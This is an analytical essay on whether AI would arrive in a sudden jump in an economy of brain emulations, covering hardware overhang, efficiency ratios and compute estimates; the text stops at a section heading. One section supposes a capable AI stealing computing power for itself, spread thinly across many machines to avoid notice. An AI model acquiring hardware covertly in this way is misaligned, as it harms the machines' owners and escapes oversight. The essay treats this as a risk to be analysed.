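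Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tries to estimate which breakthrough will come last. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, to get a spread of results. Each scenario used a level of biological detail, usually close to the electrical behaviour of pieces of neurons, and a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also used a future path for computer prices, made by fitting a random sample of historical data with a curve that eventually levels off.

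Serious scanning research started sometime in the following 30 years and took about a decade to succeed, give or take a decade. The time needed for neuroscience varied much more widely. Emulation arrived once computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

In the scenarios where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In another fifth of the runs, computers never became good enough.

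Sandberg then asks how many emulations could run, when emulation first arrives, on $1 million of hardware, which is roughly the price at which an emulation starts to compete with a human worker. When computing comes last, the answer is between 0.001 and 1, because the budgets run from $1 million to $1 billion. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number can be enormous. About half of the scenarios cluster below 1,000 emulations per million dollars, but a quarter reach several billion and a tenth reach 10¹⁶. Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take the largest numbers, which come from scenarios where the brain turns out to be surprisingly simple and neuroscientists discover this very late.

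There would also be less warning in these cases. If computing is the obstacle, people will see emulations of smaller animals working for years before a human one is affordable. But a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after decades of little apparent progress.

The percentages deserve little weight. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses, and the results change a good deal with the data. With a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience comes last in 51% of scenarios and computing in only 32%. The model also ignores memory, because Sandberg expected enough memory to be available long before enough processing power. The newer estimates suggest that, for an efficiently programmed emulation, enough processing power would be available first.

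More recent evidence suggests that data is the bottleneck. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Schons points out that 1980s computers could have run a model of a worm's brain, but that there is still no good model because nobody has the measurements to set it up correctly.

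That doesn't mean there is already enough hardware for an emulation economy. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the 20,000 H100-equivalents for one emulation would cost $600 million. That is about 0.002 emulations per million dollars on Sandberg's measure, close to the bottom of the range for worlds where computing is the last required technology to be ready. If neuroscientists finished their work tomorrow, the first emulations would be rare and extremely expensive. But Schons expects a human emulation to take decades, and if computers keep improving for that long, emulations could easily be plentiful by the time the scans and models are ready.

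The order of breakthroughs would matter less for the second transition if it came much later than the first. Suppose one world starts its emulation economy with 1,000 times as much hardware as another. The other could make up that difference in ten doublings, which would take about nine years at the pace of Hanson's growth model, or ten months if its hardware doubled monthly. If emulations built AI within a month, as Shulman thought possible, the AI would have little more hardware available than existed when the emulations arrived, but if they took several decades, the emulation economy would have built most of it.

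## How much of that hardware could AI use, and how large a jump would follow?

All those computers would make AI's arrival more abrupt only if AI developers could get access to them and run AI on them. In a mature emulation economy, nearly every machine would already be in use, usually running an emulation with a job.

### Outbidding the emulations

Bostrom's point about investors bidding up the price of computing describes the second of three stages (pp. 72–73). At first, a project that spends twice as much gets about twice as many computers, and it can use cloud services instead of waiting for delivery. Prices rise once digital minds occupy a large part of the world's hardware. Later, high demand leads manufacturers to expand production and build new factories, which normally takes years.

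An AI project that started in an emulation economy would face those high prices, but it could afford them if its AI needed much less hardware than an emulation. Suppose an emulation needs 100 computers and earns $100 an hour, so each computer rents for about $1 an hour. An AI that does the same job on one computer also earns $100 an hour, so its owners could pay up to 100 times the going rent without losing money. More generally, if an emulation needs *e* units of computing and an equally able AI needs *a*, the AI's owners can pay up to *e*/*a* times the going rent, where *e*/*a* is the efficiency ratio. Bostrom doesn't apply his point about prices to de novo AI, but this seems to follow from it.

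The AI's owners would rarely have to pay that much. If Hanson is right that competition pushes wages down to about the rent on hardware, many emulations couldn't afford even a small increase, and a project offering 10% above the going rate would find plenty of hardware owners willing to rent to it instead. Bostrom also notes that if only one project had mastered emulation, it might have enough market power to pay less than the usual price for computing. A project that alone had AI would be in a similar position. If several projects had AI, they would still get the machines, but they would bid against one another and the hardware owners would take most of the profit.

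The project could also fund its expansion from what its AIs earn. In the example, an hour's work by 100 AIs brings in $10,000, which is enough to rent 10,000 computers for the next hour. In practice, the project couldn't grow a hundredfold in an hour, because it would have to find jobs for the new workers, and so many of them would push wages down. But lower wages would hurt the emulations first. If wages fell by half while rents stayed the same, an emulation could no longer pay for its hardware, while an AI would still earn 50 times what its computer cost.

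So money looks like a weak barrier, but law and politics could be stronger ones. An emulation that loses its hardware stops running, perhaps forever, so emulations would have much more reason to resist eviction than a company has to resist losing a warehouse. Some would own their computers or hold long leases, and a government of emulations could forbid switching hardware to AI. A project might also want to keep its AI secret, which would make it hard to rent a large part of the world's computers. It therefore seems reasonable to ask what AI could do with 1% of the hardware, even if it would eventually get nearly all of it.

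### Taking computers without paying

AI developers could also steal computing power, and a capable AI could steal it for itself. Eckersley and Sandberg worry about stolen processing time when emulations arrive, but theft may matter even more when AI arrives, because more efficient software can run on less stolen hardware. If an AI needs a thousandth of the hardware an emulation needs, 0.1% of the world's computers could run as many AIs as there are emulations.

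Large thefts of computing power would be hard to hide. The owner of a hijacked home computer may never notice, but if someone hijacked the hardware running an emulation, the emulation would stop answering messages at work. A careful thief would do better to take a little computing power from each of many machines.

Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing emulation technology should make it safer if owners can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may make things worse if they can't. They tentatively favour open research because they see some reason to think that good security is achievable. If they're right about security, AI projects would have to rent or buy most of their hardware.

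### Would emulation hardware suit AI?

Training a modern AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and an H100 has 528 special units for this, called tensor cores. According to *SPAD* (2025), a paper on chip design for language models, these give the H100 nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but arithmetic units can take up a lot of a chip's area, which adds to its price and power use. Since tensor cores are of little use for simulating a brain, a chipmaker that sold only to emulations would probably leave them out. The rest of an H100 is seven or eight times slower than its tensor cores, so training an AI on chips without them could take seven or eight times as many chips.

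To run a finished language model, a chip has to read much of the model from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), memory limits the speed of this process, called decoding, on all practical hardware. Buyers also need several chips just to hold a frontier model, so they pay for arithmetic capacity they don't use. The paper recommends that everyone except the largest operators use chips with less arithmetic capacity and more memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) proposes similar changes for data centres, including faster links between chips and a type of flash memory with ten times the capacity.

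Emulations would also need plenty of memory and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, fast links between chips. Neither paper on language models mentions emulation, but if their recommendations are right, hardware for emulations should run language models quite well.

Memory designed for emulations might be too slow to suit AI well. An H100 can read its entire memory almost 40 times a second. An efficiently programmed emulation running at human speed uses a typical synapse only a few times a second, so designers might choose large, cheap, slow memory. A language model on such chips would write each answer slowly. Its owners could partly make up for this by having it write many answers at once, since each time the chip reads the model from memory, it can use what it read for all of them.

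If the emulation economy ran on general-purpose chips like the H100 instead, much of their arithmetic capacity would be idle even with an emulation on every machine. An emulation that needs 20,000 H100s for memory needs only 2,300 to 7,700 of them for arithmetic, and the tensor cores would be almost entirely idle. An AI project would need some memory for its model to use this spare capacity, but the memory of 8 to 16 of the 20,000 chips might be enough.

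AI could make the least use of hardware with the behaviour of neurons built into its circuits, because such chips might not run AI at all. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 online essay, mentions a similar problem. If AI needs a new kind of chip, the huge stock of older chips may be useless to it, and the overhang will be smaller until manufacturers have made enough new ones. Still, researchers in an emulation economy would develop AI on the computers they had, so the first successful design would probably run fairly well on them.

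The hardware's poor fit for training may not matter much to the size of the jump, because developers could train an AI on a small number of suitable chips and then run copies of it on the rest.

### The size of the jump

Neither Bostrom nor Hanson gives a formula for how many AIs could appear, but it's easy to write a simple one. Let *C* be the total stock of computing and *s* the share of it that AI gets. Before AI arrives, the stock runs *C*/*e* emulations. The AI's share runs *sC*/*a* AIs. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of AIs for each emulation there was before:

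(sC/a) / (C/e) = s · e/a

The size of the AI workforce relative to the emulation workforce doesn't depend on the total amount of hardware, because an economy with twice as much hardware has twice as many emulations and room for twice as many AIs. If AI takes over hardware that emulations were using, some emulations have to stop running. This makes little difference when AI uses 1% of the hardware, but if it uses half, only half the emulations are left and the number of AIs per remaining emulation is twice what the formula gives.

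An emulation needs about 20,000 H100-equivalents, and one running copy of a frontier language model needs perhaps 8 to 16. The hardware for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. If a future model needed 100 chips, the same hardware could run 200 copies.

| Efficiency ratio | AIs per emulation if AI gets 1% of the hardware | Share of the hardware that runs one AI per emulation |
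|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 1,250 | 12.5 | 0.08% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 0.04% |

If an emulation needs thousands of times as much computing power as an AI, AIs would outnumber emulations almost immediately. If it needs only 10 times as much, AIs would need a tenth of the world's computers just to match the emulations' numbers, and they would have to get those computers from owners who had time to see what was happening.

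The size of the hardware stock still matters because it determines how many AIs could run. A stock of 40 million H100-equivalents would support 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it would run 25,000 to 50,000 AIs. A billion emulations would need 2 × 10¹³ H100-equivalents, and 1% of that would run 12.5 to 25 billion AIs, more than the number of biological humans alive today. The ratio of AIs to emulations is the same in both cases.

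A larger stock also allows larger training runs. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 1% of the smaller stock could do about 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, and 1% of the larger stock could do about 6 × 10³². The missing tensor cores would reduce both figures, but by far less than the half-million-fold difference between them.

### Why a copy of a model isn't simply a person

The figures of 12.5 and 25 AIs per emulation assume that one running copy of a language model does the work of one emulation. Some copies would do much more. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo in minutes, and its chips can work on many requests at once, whereas an emulation running at human speed would take a few hours to write one memo. But a copy that can't finish a job is worth nothing to an employer who needs all of it done, however cheap it is to run. An AI that could replace a person in every part of their work,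 including years of learning on the job, might be much larger than present models and need more memory per copy.

If 25 new researchers joined each existing one, the total would probably make less than 26 times as much progress, even if the new researchers were perfect substitutes for the existing ones. They would have to divide the problem, keep track of one another's work and put the results back together. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report that these tasks could limit what millions of virtual researchers achieve, according to a summary on the *AI software progress* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Emulations would have the same difficulty, so this doesn't favour them over AI.

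### What if emulations become more efficient?

The ratios of 1,250 and 2,500 apply to an emulation far too expensive for ordinary employers. The ratio in a working emulation economy would depend on how the cost came down.

If the cost falls 1,000-fold because chips improve, the ratio doesn't change, since the same chips make the AI cheaper too. If instead programmers make an emulation run on a thousandth of the hardware, it needs 20 H100-equivalents, and the ratio falls to between 1.25 and 2.5. AI would then need 40% to 80% of the world's computers to match the emulations in number. If chips and software each contributed about a 32-fold improvement, the ratio would be 40 to 80.

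It's hard to say how far emulations could shrink, but the computing needed to match a brain's abilities gives a rough idea. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating it:

- Work out how much detail a model of the brain's mechanisms needs in order to perform the brain's tasks, then count the operations.
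- Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
- Use the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for erasing information to set an upper limit.

Carlsmith gave the most weight to the first method, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

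The emulation in these examples needs 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 300 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. It needs more because it has to work the way a particular brain works, while an AI only has to do the same tasks. If programmers could simplify an emulation until it also needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, most of this disadvantage would disappear. Some might remain, because Carlsmith estimates how much computing is probably enough for the brain's tasks, and an AI that does them quite differently from the brain may need less.

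Carlsmith's range is so wide that the ratio could be as low as 3 if an AI needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or as high as 100,000 if it needs 10¹³. The two sides of the ratio are also not independent. If neuroscientists found that the brain's abilities depend on much finer biological detail, that would probably raise the estimates for both emulations and a brain-like AI.

These comparisons also leave out memory, the main requirement for an efficiently programmed emulation. Carlsmith warns that operations per second are often not the bottleneck. He cites a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the connections, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. That wouldn't work for emulating a real person, because the wiring comes from a scan and no short rule could reproduce it. So memory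 may limit how far an emulation can shrink, and the ratio might stay large even after the arithmetic became very efficient.

Hanson, however, expects early emulation projects to find several orders of magnitude of easy savings, and competition between emulations would then keep up the pressure to find more. A ratio of 1,250 is therefore probably too high for a mature emulation economy, unless most of the savings come from chips or unless memory use proves very hard to reduce. A ratio between 10 and a few hundred seems more plausible, though there is little evidence.

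### If the first AI is expensive

There would be no jump if the first AI needed more hardware than an emulation for the same work. Bostrom allows that the first human-level machine could come from a large project running on expensive supercomputers, which its owners couldn't cheaply expand. If the machine needed 100,000 H100-equivalents, five times as many as an emulation, the ratio would be 0.2, and emulations would outbid it for the hardware to do ordinary jobs. Its owners could afford the hardware only if it did something emulations couldn't do.

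The AI would presumably need less hardware after that. If its needs fell by two thirds each year, it would become as efficient as emulations in about a year and a half, then gradually become more efficient. Employers would anticipate this, and the emulations would lose their jobs over years. A sudden jump therefore requires both a large efficiency ratio and an AI that already needs little hardware when it first becomes good enough.

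Present language models suggest that this can happen. They were cheap to run long before they were good at most jobs, and they became useful for different jobs at different times as their abilities improved. If later AI followed this pattern in an emulation economy, it would take over contract law in one year and chip design in another, and each step would free up hardware for the next. The formula would then describe a series of smaller jumps, each within one occupation.

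### How much better software has gained on the same hardware

New programs have been hundreds of times more efficient than old ones before. *Measuring hardware overhang* examines the gains in chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. The essay tested Stockfish 8, a much later program, in 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs, limiting how many positions it could examine. It then used old speed tests to work out which computers these limits corresponded to.

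Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at about 68 million instructions per second. A 1994 desktop computer with an Intel 486 processor could run 70 million. So Stockfish could have beaten the world champion on an ordinary desktop three years before Deep Blue did on a supercomputer. At its largest, this overhang equaled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

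The gap was smaller on even older machines, because no program can do much on a very slow computer. The author also gave the simulated old machines a fixed amount of memory, which some of them wouldn't have had. Chess is a narrow game that people had been programming computers to play since the 1950s, so the result can only show that a factor of several hundred is possible.

Language models are closer to the kind of AI that might replace emulations. *The Price of Progress (2025)* finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. After accounting for competition and cheaper hardware, the paper attributes about a threefold improvement a year to better algorithms. At that rate, a program would become 1,250 to 2,500 times cheaper to run in about seven years. The paper's estimate is the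 most relevant measurement for the efficiency ratio because it concerns the cost of using a model.

Most other estimates concern the computing needed to train one:

- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates, including the threefold one above. They imply that the required computing halves every six to eight months.
- In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
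- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how little computing later developers need to match an ability that someone has already reached. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI.) The answer falls by half every two months.

Ho warns that some of this progress comes from better training data. Some also comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, had 40% fewer parameters than the model it learned from, kept 97% of its abilities, and took 3% as much computing to train. But someone has to train the large model first, and estimates often leave out the computing used to do so.

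A related finding complicates the claim that the stock of hardware cancels out. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. They estimated from other research that the remaining improvements contributed less than another factor of 10, so the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

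Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, as Ho reports them, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The same software breakthrough is therefore worth more to someone with more computers. Ho points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³, so the exact size of the effect at large scale is uncertain.

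The formula treats *e* and *a* as fixed, but if the pattern holds, an emulation economy's hardware would lower *a*. Developers with that much hardware could train very large models, get more out of each new algorithm, and distil the results into small models that need little compute to run. This would raise the efficiency ratio, so more computers would mean more AIs per emulation after all, though nobody has measured by how much.

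### Compared with a world that builds AI first

In a world without emulations, AI has to start with the computers people have already built, whether for AI or for other purposes. If all 40 million H100-equivalents ran AI, they could run 2.5 to 5 million copies of a model that needs 8 to 16 chips, or one AI for every 700 to 1,400 of the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers. In the emulation economy, with a ratio of 1,250 or more, 1% of the hardware is enough for at least 12.5 AIs per emulation.

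The difference arises because an AI can use the large block of hardware that runs each emulated worker, but it can't use a human worker's brain. If *H* is the number of human workers and *C*₀ the stock of computing in the AI-first world, that world has *sC*₀/(*aH*) AIs per worker. The emulation economy has *se*/*a*. For the same share and the same AI, the jump is larger in the emulation economy whenever *e* is larger than *C*₀/*H*, the amount of computing per human worker.

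*C*₀/*H* is currently about 0.01 H100-equivalents. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100-equivalents, the jump would be almost two million times larger, and even if each needed only 20, it would be about 1,750 times larger. On this measure, the emulation economy's disadvantage doesn't depend on emulations being extremely wasteful.

An AI-first world could have more hardware by the time it succeeded, though. If AI took decades longer and the hardware stock grew a thousandfold, there would be about 11 H100-equivalents per human worker, and the jump would be about half as large as in an economy of very lean emulations. Training also creates an overhang. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computing to train as to classify one picture. A developer that has just trained a large model usually has enough chips to run many thousands of copies, even without an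 emulation economy.

A few million AIs could make a difference even though they would be a tiny addition to the world's workforce. If their owners put them all to work on improving AI, they would probably outnumber the people doing that work today. In an emulation economy, large numbers of fast emulations could already be doing AI research, in which case a few million AIs would be a much smaller addition relative to the existing researchers.

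## Would abundant hardware bring AI before a large overhang could form?

A compute overhang forms only if AI software lags behind hardware. An emulation economy would add computers very quickly, but it could also use them to develop that software sooner.

### What keeps software behind

Shulman and Sandberg examined an argument common among AI pioneers that computers as powerful as a brain would soon be cheap and human-level AI would follow within two decades. Grace (2015) describes how the wait could be even shorter if the brain uses only easy algorithmic ideas. Somebody would then get something like human-level AI as soon as large projects could afford as much computation as a brain performs.

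The record up to 2010 suggested a longer lag. According to *Why early singularities are softer*, computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970, and 20 times as many people worked in computer science, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. The post attributes this to work that has to be done in order, because new ideas build on earlier ones and experiments take time. 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. This evidence looks weaker now, since much of the progress after 2010 came from training neural networks on far more hardware.

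The pace of hardware matters too. Bostrom gives no numbers for his argument that fast hardware progress makes programmers find AI late, but a simple case shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that once computers are just good enough, programmers still need *W* years to find the software, and that hardware doubles every *T* years. When AI arrives, the hardware exceeds the minimum by a factor of

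2^(*W*/*T*)

If the search takes ten years and hardware doubles every two, the surplus is 32-fold. If hardware doubles every year, it is about 1,000-fold.

### Fast minds and slow computers

Emulated programmers could shorten the search by thinking faster. At 1,000 times human speed, they could do ten years of work in less than four days, and hardware would hardly change in that time. If hardware doubles every two years, they would experience 2,000 years between doublings.

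In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Shulman, Salamon lists "subjectively slower computers" among the safety advantages of emulations. The talk cites Yudkowsky's joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Salamon expects this law to stop for emulations because they would speed up along with their computers, which would help them keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. Salamon doesn't mention overhang here, but the same reasoning bears on Bostrom's mechanism. Human programmers get more computing for each hour of thought every year, but emulations would not if they used better hardware to think faster.

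An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, though, needs about 1,000 times the arithmetic of one running at human speed, or 2.3 to 7.7 million H100s. A world with 40 million H100-equivalents could run only 5 to 17 such researchers, even if it ran nothing else. An economy with enough hardware for a billion ordinary emulations could run at least 26,000 of these fast researchers on 1% of it. So Salamon's argument applies much better to a mature emulation economy than to a new one.

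Emulations would design chips as well as AI, so hardware would also improve faster. As a teenager, Yudkowsky used to ask what happens to Moore's law "when computers are doing the research". But hardware progress would have to speed up enormously to keep pace with the fastest researchers. On Hanson's slower growth model, the hardware stock doubles about every ten months, which is 830 years to someone running at 1,000 times human speed. Even a monthly doubling would take 83 subjective years. For that researcher to experience a doubling every two years, as a human might, hardware would have to double every 18 hours.

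Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, no longer expects Moore's law to play much of a role, partly because new chip factories take so long to pay off. He also notes that some fields would gain more than others from faster thinkers. Mathematicians are limited mainly by how fast they can think, while particle physicists have to wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescope time. AI research is somewhere in between, since it depends on computers, but reprogramming them takes less time than building a factory. Faster thinking should therefore speed up AI research more than it speeds up the supply of chips.

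The main weakness in Salamon's argument is that experiments take calendar time. A 90-day training run lasts about 250 years for a researcher at 1,000 times human speed. Suppose one of the ten years in the earlier example consists of experiments that nobody can speed up. If hardware doubles every ten months, the surplus is then only about 2.3-fold, compared with 32-fold in the human world. But if hardware doubles every month, the surplus is about 4,000-fold, because hardware doubles twelve times while the researchers wait.

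Researchers with centuries to plan each experiment would presumably learn more from it, and they could run many small experiments in parallel. Monthly doubling is also an extreme assumption. So Bostrom's mechanism would probably produce a smaller surplus in a mature emulation economy than in a human one, provided the emulations are trying to build AI.

The programmers and computers that AI research needs may be busy with other things. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* models progress in both hardware and algorithms as a response to research spending, instead of assuming that each improves at a fixed rate. In an emulation economy, nearly every employer would gain from cheaper chips and from emulations that need less computing power, so a lot of money would go into developing both. AI research would have to compete with that work for programmers and computers.

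### Using hardware in place of ideas

With enough hardware, researchers might not need as many ideas. *Superintelligence 27* illustrates this with a graph of hardware against software, in which each curve joins the combinations that play Go equally well. Along a curve, a bigger computer makes up for a worse program. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) uses Go as a real example, since a weak algorithm can compete with a strong one if it has much more hardware. Deep Blue did something similar in chess. An emulation economy would have so much hardware that a crude program might be good enough.

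Bostrom notes that people already know of code that would produce a superintelligent agent if they could run it with an enormous amount of computing power. His example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, which would need a physically impossible computer. Whether abundant hardware would bring AI before a large overhang could form depends on how much insight people can replace with computers they could actually build.

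AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a list of possible research projects, says the curves might be misleading because software quality may not fit on a single scale, performance may depend heavily on training data, and different problems may behave differently. The method also matters, since *Measuring hardware overhang* found that chess programs based on neural networks work less well on slow computers than classical programs do.

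It is also unknown how a general AI's performance would grow with its hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017). If doubling the hardware more than doubled the performance, a giant system that cost as much as a thousand workers might do the work of several thousand, long before a small AI could compete with one worker. An emulation economy could afford to build such a system early, but it would use so much hardware that little would be left for more copies.

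### A trillion times more computing

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, tries to imagine what raw computing power could do. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) In this thought experiment, a fairy makes all computers a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. The largest AI training runs of the next few years then use 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³, but researchers have only the ideas they really had by 2020. Kokotajlo suggests five things they could build:

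- A game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on 30,000 video games and then on the internet.
- A language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, whose copies work together in large bureaucracies. The developers keep the bureaucracies that perform best and breed new ones from them.
- A simulated planet on which creatures evolve intelligence.
- An automated engineering lab that tests thousands of designs in very detailed simulations.
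- A simulated brain based on a rough scan, with the missing details filled in at random. Developers run 100,000 versions for a simulated year each, adjust the model, and repeat this 100,000 times.

Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that at least one such project would produce transformative AI by the end of 2020, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This is a judgement about an imaginary world, and Kokotajlo says that he isn't an AI scientist. But an emulation economy could eventually have that much computing power without a fairy. A billion emulations at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each would use

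10⁹ × 10¹⁸ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP a year

so 10³⁵ FLOP is about three years of everything the economy computes.

The brain-scan project would be much easier in an emulation economy, which would already have a billion working emulations. Kokotajlo's researchers start with a brain that probably produces gibberish. Researchers in an emulation economy could start by making small changes to a working emulation, if they were allowed to experiment on copies of people. Their search could take far fewer than ten billion trials, and it would produce neuromorphic AI.

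### Could they rerun evolution?

The most expensive of these methods is to evolve intelligence from scratch. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computing this would take by adding up what happened in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Most of our ancestors over that time were probably tiny, so Cotra treats the average one as a nematode worm, whose nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP/s. With about 10²¹ of them alive at any time, over about 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

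10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Enough computers to run a billion emulations would need about 3.2 million years for this. If they were H100s with their tensor cores available, they might be eight times faster, but they would still need 400,000 years.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked the estimate by calculating how much computing the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support if living things were as efficient as a human body or brain. Their upper limits are 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which would shorten the wait to between 600,000 and two million years. Neither estimate includes the cost of simulating the world in which the animals live.

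Waiting for more hardware wouldn't easily solve this. If the hardware stock kept doubling every ten months, the economy would reach a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 18 more years. But if energy efficiency improved only as fast as computer prices fall in Hanson's model, the computers would by then need power on the scale of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

Researchers wouldn't have to copy evolution's methods, however. Cotra points out that natural populations are as large as their environment can feed, which is probably far larger than necessary, and that survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained land animals, reducing the food that big brains require, and scattering puzzles that dispense food when solved. Nobody knows whether such shortcuts would cut the required computation by a factor of a million, but if they did, the process would take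 about three years.

Cotra also considers methods that would need much less computing, based on how much a person learns in a lifetime or on how neural networks behave as they grow. The table gives Cotra's central estimates of the computing needed with the methods of 2020, and how long an economy of a billion emulations would take to do it.

| Method | FLOP | All the hardware | 1% of the hardware |
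|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about as a child does, but with 1,000 times the computing | 10²⁷ | 1 second | 2 minutes |
| Train a roughly brain-sized network on very short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 hours | 12 days |
| Train a similar network on tasks that take months or years | 10³⁸ | 3,000 years | 300,000 years |
| Rerun evolution | 10⁴¹ | 3 million years | 300 million years |

No real training run could finish in a second, because many of its steps have to happen in order. Still, the table shows how much depends on the method. A project with 1% of the hardware could try the two methods that need the least compute many times over, but it would have no realistic chance with the two that need the most unless it had better ideas.

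Kokotajlo reads Cotra as giving a roughly 50% chance that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. That estimate may have been too cautious. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, concludes that Cotra's premises held up well but that the date Cotra derived from them, around 2050, was about twenty years too late.

### When AI would still come late

If emulations come first, something has already kept AI from arriving, and none of these sources discusses what that implies. A world with 40 million H100-equivalents could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year using 1% of them. If methods that need little compute worked, somebody would probably have built AI before there were any emulations. The row of the table with the lowest compute requirement is therefore less likely to be right in a world where emulations come first, unless people had been holding AI back.

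That still leaves a wide range of computing requirements for which the emulation economy's own growth would bring AI. On the way to a billion emulations, the computing that 1% of the hardware can do in a year rises by nearly five orders of magnitude, to about 3 × 10³² FLOP. If AI needs an amount within that range, researchers could find it soon after that much computing becomes available to them.

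The lag would also be short if people learned how thinking works by studying emulations. *Why early singularities are softer* describes this possibility as fairly good news, because AI would then come early, while hardware was still scarce. Such learning seems likely enough, since neuroscientists could stop an emulation at any moment, record every cell, change something and run it again, which nobody can do with a living brain.

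The usual reason to expect a long lag before AI is that an insight is missing, but this would delay emulations less than it would delay us. At 1,000 times human speed, a century of thought takes five weeks. The hardware stock could grow much in the meantime only if the insight required many centuries of thought or a long series of slow experiments.

A ban on AI could cause a much longer lag, since emulations' faster thinking wouldn't shorten it. A lack of interest could do the same, because emulations who already do every job may see little reason to invent their own replacements, and employers may prefer workers whose abilities they understand. But nearly everyone would have to lack interest, since a single firm that expected AI to save most of its hardware costs would have a strong reason to try developing it.

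### Early AI could still be dangerous

Even an early AI could have spare hardware, since the chips that trained it can also run copies of it. Cotra expects a transformative model to need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run. A project that trained one with 10³¹ FLOP on 1% of the emulation economy's hardware could then run a billion copies on the same machines, one for every emulation, if the machines had enough memory. In this case, there would be a large jump even with no lag.

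A brute-force AI might need much more hardware than that for each copy, which would make its start more gradual. But Yudkowsky points out that an AI with poor algorithms and a lot of hardware has more to gain from better algorithms. Building a slow AI on a huge computer, hoping for time to react, could amount to giving it a large supply of spare hardware in advance. He is unsure how much weight to give this argument. It suggests that the takeoff could begin slowly and speed up once the AI, or the emulations studying it, found a more efficient design.

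If abundant hardware brought AI early, its makers might also not understand it. Bostrom considers brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms undesirable because they can succeed without full understanding, whereas a more mathematical approach would force programmers to understand their work. Abundant hardware makes brute-force methods easier. It also gives small projects a better chance of building AI, which *Superintelligence 27* lists as a danger because small projects are less likely to be careful. A slow takeoff would give emulations more time to study an AI built by brute force, but they would start with very little idea of how it worked or what its goals were.

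## How fast would the takeoff be, and by whose clock?

A large first jump in the number of AIs wouldn't by itself determine how quickly they then improved. In Bostrom's schematic equation, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. He works through a numerical example on pages 75 and 76 of *Superintelligence*.

### Bostrom's example

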